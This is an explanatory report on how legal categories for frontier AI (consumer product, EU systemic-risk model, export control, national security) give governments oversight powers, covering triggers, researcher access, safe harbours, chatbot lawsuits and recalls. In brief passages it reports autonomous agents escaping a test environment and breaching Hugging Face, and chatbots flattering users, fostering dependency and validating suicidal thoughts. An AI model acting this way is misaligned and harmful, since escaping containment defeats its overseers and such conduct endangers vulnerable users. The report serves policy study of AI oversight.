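# Legal Categories for Frontier AI and the Oversight Tools They Create

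## How a legal category gives a government powers over AI

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Governments have dealt with them under consumer product law, rules on systemic risk, export controls and national-security powers, some of which are much older than the models. Each treats a model as a different kind of thing, and this classification, the model's *legal category*, determines which statutes apply and which agencies may act. A *trigger* is the test that brings a model or a company into a category, such as a measure of how much computing went into training. An *oversight tool* is any power or procedure for examining, restricting or correcting a model or its developer.

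The category matters because a regulatory agency generally has only the powers that a statute gives it, over the things that the statute covers. In the United States, courts enforce these limits. For example, a federal energy law lets the Department of Energy set efficiency standards for "small electric motors". In 2010 the department issued a rule that counted motors of up to 3 horsepower as small. A manufacturers' association sued, arguing that motors above 1 horsepower were too powerful to count as small. The court found the statute ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable, and upheld the rule.

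*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law and AI, argues that the same rule would be harder to defend today. In 2011, judges had to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so a court would now choose the better of the two readings. If Congress passed a law on "frontier models" and left the term vague, a developer could challenge the agency's definition by arguing that another reading is better. Congress can prevent this by expressly telling an agency to define the term. But a very broad grant of power raises a problem under the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency to have clear authority from Congress before it decides matters of great economic and political importance.

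Officials who want to act quickly therefore have a reason to look for an existing statute that can be read to cover an AI model. Suppose a Californian company trains a large general-purpose model, sells it as a chatbot in America and Europe, and finds that the model can write working attacks on software. Every row below refers to this same model.

| Category | Trigger | Agency or court | Main power |
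|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer product | A user sues over an injury | US courts | Damages, and discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant internal documents |
| Source of systemic risk | Training compute above 10²⁵ operations, or an official decision | European Commission | Duties to assess and reduce risks and to report serious incidents |
| Dual-use export | A finding that the technology has military as well as civilian uses | US Commerce Department | Licensing of exports |
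| National-security matter | A finding that the model exceeds a classified threshold of cyber capability | National Security Agency | Classified testing, with early access for chosen partners |

Two of these rows already have well-known examples. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the non-profit Future of Life Institute grades AI companies twice a year, reports that Anthropic released its model Fable 5 to the public in June 2026 and that the Commerce Department ordered its suspension within days under an export-control directive. It also describes a growing number of wrongful-death suits against OpenAI and Google over their chatbots.

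### Triggers and their faults

Legislators writing rules for AI have mostly used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into making a model, to decide when the rules apply. A developer can estimate this figure before training starts, so it knows early whether the law will apply. A regulator could in principle check the figure, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compared three jurisdictions and found that all of them rely on developers' own figures and none has an independent technical means of verifying them.

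Even an honestly reported compute figure can mislead, because compute is a proxy for capability, and capability is a proxy for risk. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists ways to build a frontier model without crossing the compute threshold, taken from earlier work by Pistillo and Villalobos. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model (train it further on selected data), reuse components of existing models, expand a model, or let it do more computing each time it answers. That last method adds nothing to the training total. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) similarly criticizes early rules for counting the compute used in pre-training, the first stage of training, just as later stages and computing at answering time were becoming more important.

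A fixed threshold can also cover too much. Training compute for frontier systems has doubled about every six months, so a threshold that once covered only a handful of models may later cover unremarkable ones. American export controls had this problem in the 1990s, when they defined a supercomputer by its millions of theoretical operations per second. Commercial machines soon exceeded the threshold, and the Clinton administration had to revise it repeatedly to protect American manufacturers. Eventually the measure became obsolete, which left the controls ineffective at best for several years.

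A capability trigger covers models based on what they can do, instead of using an operation count as a stand-in. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked, broadly defined the models it covered as those that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities automatically. Capability is harder to measure than an operation count, and good benchmarks for general-purpose models are notoriously hard to build. Capabilities also can't be tested until the model exists, so the trigger comes too late to govern training. And a test of *general* ability misses a narrow system that is dangerous in one field and poor at everything else, a gap that Brundage and colleagues acknowledge in their own definition of frontier AI.

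Company size, measured by revenue or spending, is even easier to administer, but regulators can learn little about a model from it. A revenue test would miss a laboratory that sells nothing and keeps its systems in-house. A fixed spending threshold covers fewer models as computing gets cheaper. The final text of SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, had this problem. It required a training cost above $100 million in addition to more than 10²⁶ operations, and only a new statute could have changed the dollar figure. The May 2024 draft had no cost requirement and also covered any later model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations did in 2024. That performance test, which the final text dropped, would have brought in more models as algorithms improved.

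Under official designation, an authorized person or body names the models or companies that a category covers. The European Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, and Executive Order 14409 relies on a finding by the director of the National Security Agency. Designation can cover a model that falls below every numerical threshold. But the developer may not anticipate it, and if the test is classified, outsiders cannot judge whether officials applied it correctly. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* raises the related concern that very broad definitions give unelected officials discretion over which models to regulate.

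A less common idea is to regulate what is unfamiliar. Under American chemicals law, a substance missing from the Environmental Protection Agency's list counts as new, and its maker must clear it with the agency before producing it. If AI were regulated this way, a model would leave the category once regulators understood it, but someone would have to decide when that had happened.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that most risks vary continuously, so any threshold will fit some cases badly. It therefore matters how quickly officials can change the threshold. An American agency must normally publish a proposed rule change, take comments and answer them, which takes from several months to several years. It can skip steps for "good cause", as the Commerce Department's export-control bureau did in October 2023 when it waived the usual 30-day wait for a rule on sales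 of advanced chips to China.

### What researchers need from a developer

A power to examine a model is worth little if the examiner sees only what any customer sees. This affects both independent safety researchers and external auditors. An *independent safety researcher* works outside both the developer and the government and is free to publish. An *external auditor* checks a developer's controls under contract, and the developer usually pays the fee. Their technical needs overlap a good deal. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts these needs into access to the model, information about it, and time.

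Ordinary query access means sending prompts and reading answers. It is enough to find many ways around a model's safeguards. It is also the right kind of access for some work, such as testing whether a company notices abuse spread over several accounts, because the researcher needs to look like any other customer. But when a released model fails to give dangerous help, the tester often cannot tell whether the model lacks the ability or a safeguard stopped it. Limits on the number of queries may also keep the results from being statistically significant.

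Several kinds of deeper access address this. A "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse requests, shows what the model can do when it doesn't refuse. The model's raw reasoning, the text it produces before its answer, can help distinguish a refusal from a real failure. Charnock and colleagues still class both as black-box access, because the tester sees only the model's outputs. Their grey-box level adds fine-tuning, which can reveal hidden harmful behaviour, and access to the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word. A tester can use those probabilities to estimate how often a behaviour occurs without sampling thousands of answers. At the white-box level, the tester can also inspect and alter the model's internal states.

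None of this requires handing over the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A developer can offer white-box tools through an interface while keeping the weights on its own servers. But a researcher who has the weights is independent, because the developer cannot later switch off access. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Supporting External Safety Research* listed DeepSeek, Meta and Zhipu AI as publishing the weights of their frontier models, and Google and xAI as publishing only the weights of lesser models.

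A legal category can also let a government require developers to disclose what went into the training data, what their own tests found, which safeguards run in the product, and what incidents have occurred. Developers can disclose very little of this and still say they disclosed something. OpenAI once gave METR, a non-profit evaluator, an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. A full internal report with transcripts would let the evaluator judge that for itself.

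Charnock and colleagues build three access levels from these elements. AL1 combines black-box access with minimal information and suits a minor update. AL2 combines grey-box access with substantial information and suits a marked jump in capability. AL3 combines white-box access with comprehensive information and suits a step change or a release decision that depends on the result. They match the levels to wording in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. The code does specify a length of time, at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

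An examiner sometimes needs more queries or computing power rather than more access to a model. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied their access to a model's internals, the number of queries they could make and their size. When the auditor had to estimate how differently a classifier treated two groups of people, queries and auditor size mattered more than access to the internals. Access was decisive when the task was to catch a developer passing off the response to one input as the response to another. In a lie-detection task on four language models, the first step from outputs into the internal layers mattered most, and deeper access did not always help with kinds of lie that the auditor had not trained on. The classifiers were small and the language models well short of the frontier,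 so the exact trade-offs between access, queries and auditor size probably won't carry over to frontier models. The result still gives a regulator room to negotiate, since a company that refuses to open its model's internals may be able to offer more queries or computing power instead.

Developers have reason to be cautious about deep access, because word probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture and a helpful-only model could help an attacker carry out a cyberattack. Charnock and colleagues believe that temporary accounts, on-site review and non-disclosure agreements can contain most of this risk. But non-disclosure agreements make deep access safer for the developer by restricting what researchers may say, which makes the researchers' role somewhat more like an auditor's.

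### Access when no category applies

Where no law requires a developer to give outsiders access, they need its consent. Brundage and colleagues describe evaluations under one-off, confidential contracts whose terms neither regulators nor the public usually see. The developer can substantially influence timing, scope and publication. The industry's own account is similar. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, leaves developers to decide when and how deeply to involve assessors, based on what is likely to be most informative. Evaluators also need to be invited back, and Brundage and colleagues think this implicitly pressures them to avoid findings that might lose them access to the next model.

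Publication is usually the hardest term to agree on. In 2025 Anthropic gave early snapshots of a model to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, and to Apollo Research, a private evaluator. Both could publish independently, but only after the company had reviewed and possibly redacted their findings, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). Government testers in the United States also depend on companies' agreement. According to the newsletter article *US to evaluate upcoming models*, Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's evaluation body, models with few or no guardrails, and Anthropic and OpenAI accepted similar terms in 2024.

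A researcher without an invitation can open an ordinary account, but the terms of service then limit what research is allowed. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the November 2025 terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI. All five prohibit "platform abuse", which often includes breaching a model's guardrails, as safety testers try to do. The wording varies so much between companies, and changes so unpredictably, that researchers have to guess whether a borderline project is allowed.

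*A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) told US policymakers that companies were discouraging safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who exposed flaws. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reported that none of seven leading developers offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation.

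All these authors favour the same remedy, a *safe harbour*, which is a promise not to punish good-faith research if the researcher follows certain rules. Brundage and colleagues want it to cover account suspensions as well as lawsuits, since a suspension can also end a project. In return, researchers would disclose flaws responsibly and would not misuse or take sensitive data. A developer could promise most of this by contract now, without legislation. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) presents model legal language for a safe harbour, a standard flaw report, and a plan for a centre that would pass each report to every company affected. At present, a researcher who finds a flaw common to several models might tell only one developer.

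In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes that pay researchers for reporting security flaws, launched a safe harbour for AI research. A company that adopts it commits not to sue researchers, to grant them limited exemptions from its terms of service, and to support them if a third party brings a claim. The safe harbour covers only systems that the company owns or controls. According to HackerOne's guide for companies, *Safe Harbor*, adoption does not change a programme's scope, so a company whose programme lists only its website has still not invited researchers to test its model. New programmes include HackerOne's older safe harbour for conventional security research by default, but companies have to opt in to the one for AI.

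The nearest US government equivalent is a 2022 Justice Department policy against prosecuting good-faith security research under the main federal anti-hacking statute. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal officer, told CyberScoop that the policy does not necessarily apply to all AI research (*HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*). For example, a study of whether a chatbot encourages self-harm may involve no security flaw in the usual sense.

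The leading developers have preferred to run their own programmes. OpenAI selects members of its testing network by application and commissions their work, in some cases for as little as five to ten hours a year. Anthropic's disclosure policy supports researchers' right to publish vulnerabilities but requires them to give notice first and asks them to coordinate the timing. Huo (2026) reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that both companies were expanding their work with outside evaluators by autumn 2026, amid continuing doubts about the field's independence. Other companies do less of this work. In the July 2026 Future of Life Institute index, no company scored above C+ for risk assessment, which includes outside testing, and four of the nine failed.

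Governments have done more for invited evaluators than for independent researchers. Companies that sign the European code must obtain independent external evaluations if they can find qualified assessors, but signing is voluntary, and Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed by January 2026. A safe harbour protects only what researchers do with the access they already have. Researchers who want a helpful-only model or a company's incident records without the developer's consent need a law that compels disclosure.

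### Four questions for each case

The cases that follow can be compared by what brings a model into the category, what powers the category gives a government, who may examine the model, and what outsiders may learn and publish.

A breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, shows how an incident is investigated when a law written for frontier AI does not cover it. Autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", but it defines them narrowly, around death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The breach did not meet that definition, so SB 53 did not require anyone to report it. In the only external investigation, which Goyal and colleagues describe, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices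 on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

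## The chatbot lawsuits: AI as a consumer product

A family suing an AI company can use discovery to demand internal documents that an outside researcher could only ask for. Discovery requires an injury and a claim that a court is willing to hear, but it doesn't depend on any statute about AI. Since October 2024, bereaved families, and more recently state governments, have brought such claims against OpenAI and Character Technologies, which runs the companion chatbot Character.AI. Most families argue that a chatbot is a consumer product, subject to the same liability rules as a car or a water heater.

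### What the *Garcia* order held

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died by suicide in February 2024, after months of conversations with characters on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google in federal court in Florida. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case. They argued that Character.AI was a service, so product liability law did not apply, and that its output was speech users had a constitutional right to receive.

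On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let the product liability, negligence and wrongful-death claims continue. She dismissed a claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress and the claims against Google's parent company, according to MLex's *Character Technologies, Google must face US claims over teen's suicide* (2025). The Dispatch explained that a judge at this stage assumes everything the plaintiff alleges is true and asks whether the plaintiff could then win.

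Commentators disagree about how much the judge decided. An early account, *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech*, and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* both read the ruling broadly. *Is an AI Chatbot a Product*, from the law firm Winston & Strawn, read it as covering only defects in the app's design.

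Conway's wording supports the narrower reading. Florida's strict liability rule applies to "products" but doesn't define the word, and courts generally refuse to apply it to ideas, words or images. Conway therefore held that Character.AI was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims concerned defects in the app's design, but not where they concerned ideas the characters expressed. Garcia's design complaints were that the app did not confirm users' ages, had no way to report problems, gave characters human mannerisms and did not let users exclude indecent content. She also complained about what the characters said, such as their remarks about suicide.

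So Conway answered the product question for that case, but only for claims about design. She did not find that the app was defective, or that a defect caused Setzer's death. She wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that chatbot output was speech at that stage, but she did not rule that it wasn't. The free-speech group FIRE called her analysis of this point cursory in its *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*.

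Design will be hard to separate from expression. Conway treated human mannerisms as design, but a language model's mannerisms appear in its words, so a defendant can argue that a warm or flattering tone is also expression.

Conway also held that Google could be liable as the maker of a defective component if, as Garcia alleged, it had helped build the language model inside Character.AI and supplied the computing it needed. This part of the order has drawn less notice, but it matters more to companies that build frontier models. By the same reasoning, a developer that helps another company build the developer's model into an app could be liable for the app.

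Character Technologies and Google settled with Garcia in January 2026 on undisclosed terms, so no appeals court reviewed the order. The order is one trial judge's ruling and does not bind other courts. Eric Goldman, a law professor, had warned that early wins like this one might give plaintiffs false hope (Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*).

### The cases against OpenAI

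Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. Their lawyers at Edelson (2026) describe the case as the first wrongful-death suit against the company. The parents allege that the model GPT-4o made Adam psychologically dependent, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI has responded that Adam breached its terms by misusing ChatGPT, which it says urged him to seek help more than a hundred times.

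More suits followed. On 3 February 2026, in San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), Judge Stephen Murphy granted a petition to handle twelve of them together as the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases (JCCP 5431). OpenAI supported coordination and the Raine family opposed it. Murphy paused all twelve cases until a coordination judge took over, and barred new discovery motions in the meantime. Coordination keeps courts from having to decide the same questions repeatedly, but a family whose case was further along has to wait for the others.

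Judge Ethan Schulman now runs the proceeding. In August he approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs, who are also suing Microsoft, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By 1 December 2026 the group had grown to 33 lawsuits, and a central question was still whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, according to local outlet Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software-based service". If Schulman agrees, the strict liability claims will probably fail, but the negligence claims could continue.

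OpenAI is making the same argument in Florida, where victims of a 2025 shooting at Florida State University allege that ChatGPT helped the gunman. The company has asked a federal court to dismiss three of the suits, arguing that a chatbot is not a product and that OpenAI is not liable for criminal use of factual information (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*).

State governments have found a way to sue without settling whether a chatbot is a product. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026 under its law on deceptive and unfair trade practices, and also claimed that ChatGPT is a public nuisance. Such a law applies to claims about services as well as goods, so the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) can call ChatGPT a product in one paragraph and an online service in another without harming the case. The state mainly objects to OpenAI telling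 parents that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers. In September a federal judge sent the suit back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

On 14 October eight more states filed coordinated suits against OpenAI: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the complaints share large identical passages. The states allege that OpenAI made false safety claims, designed its product to build dependency, and collected children's data without proper consent. They also cite the Hugging Face breach, and Iowa has a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. SB 53 did not cover that breach, but Iowa can still try to use consumer law against the testing that led to such incidents.

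### How a plaintiff proves a product case

Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) follows the usual structure, alleging design defect and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. For negligence, the plaintiff must show that the company failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, a careful company can still lose because the claim depends on the condition of the product. The plaintiff must show that the product was defective when it left the company's control, that the plaintiff or someone else the company could foresee being harmed was injured, and that the defect was a substantial cause of the injury.

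A *design defect* is a fault in the plan of a product, so every unit has it. In California, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. Under the second test, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the company must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. The jury considers how serious and likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost and what drawbacks it would have had. Many other states make the plaintiff prove that a reasonable safer design existed.

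One feature at issue in the Raine case is that ChatGPT continues a conversation after a user has repeatedly described plans for suicide. The family proposes that the system instead detect and stop such conversations, point the user to help and alert a human reviewer. To show that this was feasible, the family alleges that OpenAI already used the same technology to block requests for copyrighted material, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*.

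Feasibility is not enough, because the alternative has drawbacks of its own. Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 is dangerous, and that a detector catches 90% of those but also wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. In 10,000 conversations, it would stop nine of the ten dangerous ones and interrupt about 100 harmless ones. Some of the people interrupted would be novelists or nursing students, who would be annoyed. Others would be distressed people who were getting some comfort, and cutting them off could do harm. A jury might still find these interruptions acceptable in exchange for nine interventions, especially if the system only offered help and called in a reviewer. The family would then have to persuade the jury that an intervention would probably have saved Adam. The real error rates are in OpenAI's test records, which is one reason discovery matters so much to these cases.

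National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) questions whether this test suits language models. No programmer wrote the harmful sentence, so nobody can identify a line of code that should have been different. The article quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who has written that developers do not know precisely why a model produces one word rather than another. This is a serious problem for a plaintiff who argues that the model should have been trained differently. It matters much less for claims about detectors, age checks, memory settings and limits on long sessions, because engineers add these around a model and can compare the product with and without them.

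*Failure to warn* concerns what the company told users. In California, the plaintiff must show that the company knew of the risk or could have known of it from the science of the time, that ordinary users would not have recognized it, and that the company gave no adequate warning. The lack of a warning must also have contributed to the harm. Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app had she known the dangers. Conway let the claim proceed on that allegation, without requiring Garcia to show that she usually read warnings.

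### Recalling a model

Under the Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) can take most household goods off the market, which a court award of damages doesn't do. A company must report to the CPSC when it learns of a defect that could create a substantial risk of injury. Most recalls are voluntary agreements. If a company refuses, the CPSC can hold a formal hearing and order it to stop sales, notify buyers, and repair, replace or refund the product. For an imminent hazard, the CPSC can go straight to federal court.

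The act covers any "article" or component produced or distributed for consumers to use at home, at school, in recreation "or otherwise". It excludes cars, medicines and several other goods that have their own regulators. Software inside a physical product can clearly be part of a recall. In 2014 Nest Labs recalled about 440,000 smoke alarms because a feature that let people silence them by waving could delay an alarm. The remedy was an automatic software update that disabled the feature.

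A chatbot on a website probably falls outside the recall power unless Congress amends the act, while a talking toy that uses the same model falls inside it. The word "article" ordinarily means a physical thing. In *ClearCorrect v. International Trade Commission* (2015), a federal appeals court read it that way in a trade statute and held that digital files sent from abroad were not articles. The safety act is a different statute, and one could argue that its phrase "or otherwise" is broad and that ChatGPT is plainly for consumers. But since *Loper Bright*, the CPSC could not expect judges to defer to its reading of the act.

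Toys also show how product status can help independent researchers, who can buy a toy and test it. In November 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, reported that a teddy bear running on an OpenAI model would discuss sexual topics and dangerous objects. The maker, FoloToy, temporarily withdrew the bear, and OpenAI cut off the company's access to its models, both without needing an order from the CPSC.

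A regulator with the power to recall a hosted model might order the developer to take it offline, return users to an earlier version, switch off one feature or retrain it. OpenAI carried out a voluntary recall of this kind in April 2025, when it withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering. A hosted model is in one way easier to recall than a toaster, because the developer controls every copy. But retraining can change behaviour unrelated to the defect, so the regulator would need tests of the retrained model before allowing its return. Taking the model offline would immediately cut off businesses that had built products on it. If the developer has published the weights, it can stop distributing them but cannot retrieve the copies people have already downloaded.

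Both the EU AI Act and the June 2026 shutdown of an Anthropic model, which some people called a recall, rest on powers outside American consumer law.

Even where the CPSC has authority, outsiders may learn little. The CPSC must normally give a manufacturer notice and a chance to comment before publishing information that identifies it. The agency must also generally keep a company's own defect reports confidential unless it files a complaint, reaches a settlement or gets the company's consent. A researcher would usually see the recall notice but not the tests behind it.

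### The European directive

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, defines software as a product, settling by legislation what American judges are deciding case by case. Its preamble adds that this applies whether the software is stored on a device or accessed through the cloud, and that the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. The directive applies to products put on the market from 9 December 2026. A model already on sale before then can come under the new rules if a later update substantially modifies it. Open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt.

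An injured person must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In deciding this, a court must consider any ability the product has to keep learning after sale. Damage includes medically recognized harm to psychological health, which suits chatbot claims. However, the preamble excludes "information" from the definition of a product, so a European defendant will probably argue, as Character Technologies did, that the harm came from what the chatbot said.

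The rules on evidence partly make up for the lack of American-style discovery in most European countries. A claimant who presents enough facts to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. If the company does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely. This last presumption, which American plaintiffs do not have, could help a family that cannot explain how a model produced a given answer.

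### What researchers can learn from the lawsuits

The lawyers who petitioned for coordination in California told the court to expect discovery of "terabytes of electronically stored data" and many witnesses to be questioned under oath. Those records could include internal safety tests, error rates, launch decisions and staff complaints. Discovery can also reach conversation logs. In a copyright case, a judge ordered OpenAI to give 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations to the plaintiffs' lawyers and experts, not to the public. Anderson Kill's *AI Weekly Update for the Week of November 2, 2025* (2025) described the case as a possible first test of access to AI system logs.

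Courts usually issue a *protective order* early in a case like this. It lets a company mark documents as confidential and forbids the other side from using them outside the lawsuit. In *Seattle Times v. Rhinehart* (1984), the Supreme Court held that such an order can stop even a newspaper from publishing what it obtained as a party. In California, once a party relies on a document at trial or in an important motion, a judge can seal it only for an overriding reason. Most documents are never used that way, and a settlement like the one in *Garcia* can end the case before any of them are.

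A researcher who wants to see the confidential material has to work as an expert for one of the parties. The expert agrees in writing to obey the protective order, examines the evidence, often on the company's terms, and writes a report that may be partly sealed. The role is similar to an external auditor's, except that either the developer or its opponent may be paying. An expert hired by the families has more reason to look for faults than an auditor paid by the developer, but may be no freer to publish them.

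The information that does become public tends to be one-sided. In September 2026, families suing over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, alleged that OpenAI's public-relations officials had overruled its safety team's recommendation to report the shooter's account to the authorities. OpenAI disputes this, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). Until a court tests the underlying records, researchers can cite the claim only as an allegation.

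Litigation may also affect what safety research companies do. Garcia alleged that Google's employees had studied the dangers of the underlying model and written internal reports. Conway held that these allegations could support an inference that Google knew the product was defective. A company's lawyers might conclude that it is safer not to write down such findings. But a company that doesn't test also faces legal risk. The California plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released ChatGPT without reasonable safety testing.

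State governments have the most power to make the records public, because they can insist on it when they settle. In 1998 settlements with the states, American tobacco companies agreed to release millions of pages of internal documents, which researchers still use. The nine states suing OpenAI could ask it to release its own internal documents, including test results. Grieving families have less reason to insist on publication when a company offers them money.

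### Is AI a product at all?

In *AI Is Not A Product*, Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, argues that product law is the wrong model for general-purpose AI. Leicht objects that it leaves no room for trade-offs. The ability that makes a model a good tutor may also make it useful to a criminal, and a company cannot defeat an injury claim by pointing to the people its model has helped. Product law also assigns responsibility according to whether a user misused a tool or the tool failed, and neither description fits well when an autonomous agent acts on vague instructions or for many users at once. Leicht also thinks product law misses harms that build up across many products. Smartphones and social media, for example, may have damaged teenagers' mental health without any single release being to blame. Leicht would rather regulate what goes into AI, including the companies that build it and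 those who control the computing power.

The families' lawyers reply that courts need no new statute. Judges developed most of product liability law themselves and have extended it to new things before. In the social media cases, Judge Carolyn Kuhl held that a company can be liable for a feature such as endless scrolling even if that feature led the user to harmful content written by someone else (Claims Journal (2025)). Conway used much the same reasoning in *Garcia*.

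Leicht is only partly right about trade-offs, because California's risk-benefit test requires a jury to weigh a design's benefits. But the jury weighs one feature in one case. It can decide whether a chatbot should interrupt a suicidal teenager, though it has no sensible way to decide whether a model that speeds up both vaccine and weapons research should exist. The objection about accumulated harm is stronger, because a plaintiff has to trace an injury to a particular defendant. Product liability also doesn't fit a model that a company uses only internally, because the company hasn't put it on the market. The Hugging Face breach, for example, began in a testing environment.

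Product law is weakest against harms that have not happened yet. A person generally cannot sue for damages before being injured. The prospect of damages can still make a company careful, as long as it could pay the likely award. That prospect deters much less when a catastrophe would cost more than the company is worth, because bankruptcy caps the company's loss. Courts can also issue *injunctions*, which order a defendant to do something or stop doing it. One of the California plaintiffs, Cedric Lacey, whose son Amaurie died, is seeking both an injunction and damages, according to Tech Justice Law.

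Florida has gone furthest. On 28 September 2026, its attorney general asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent guardrails and to keep minors off ChatGPT (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). To get the injunction, the state must normally show that it is likely to win and that waiting would cause irreparable harm, which is difficult when the model does not exist yet. If a judge granted it, someone outside OpenAI would have to decide which guardrails were good enough, and the court would have to decide how much of the model that person could examine.

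## The EU AI Act: models with "systemic risk"

A chatbot on a website probably falls outside American recall powers. Since 2 August 2026, however, the European Commission has been able to ask developers to recall general-purpose models, and to fine developers that refuse. These powers come from the EU AI Act, a 2024 law built on European product-safety rules. During negotiations, legislators added a category for the most capable models, which the Act calls "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk".

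Most of the Act treats AI much as European law treats lifts or medical devices. It sorts AI systems by their intended purpose. A company must check a high-risk system, such as one that ranks job applicants, against a list of requirements before selling it. Some systems also need approval from an outside certifier. National authorities then watch the market and can have unsafe systems withdrawn. This approach doesn't suit general-purpose models, because they have no single purpose to be checked against. The Act therefore gives their developers continuing duties, which the Commission enforces through its AI Office, instead of requiring a certificate before release.

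The chapter on models still borrows from product law. Its duties fall on a "provider" that places a model on the European market, wherever the company is based. The preamble, in a passage reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, gives model providers the procedural rights, such as the right to be heard, that manufacturers have under the EU's general market surveillance regulation.

### Which models the category covers

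The *EU AI Act* (2024), as reproduced by AGORA, defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the European market, either because the model reaches many people or because it could harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale "across the value chain", which includes the companies that build on the model. This definition does not depend on the developer's financial health, unlike systemic risk in finance, which is the danger that one institution's failure will bring down others.

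Under Article 51, a model counts as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as those models improve. Because that comparison is hard to make in practice, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations.

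Engineers often estimate training compute as six operations per parameter (one of the numbers that make up the model) for each word fragment in the training data. Training a model with 300 billion parameters on 10 trillion fragments would take about 6 × (3 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵. The European Commission generally treats a language model as general-purpose from 10²³ operations, a hundredth of that threshold.

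Under Recital 111, part of the Act's preamble, all computing meant to improve a model before deployment counts toward the threshold, including fine-tuning and the production of synthetic training data. This partly addresses Brundage and colleagues' complaint about early rules, though computing used when the model answers still doesn't count. The Commission can change the threshold through secondary legislation and is reviewing it.

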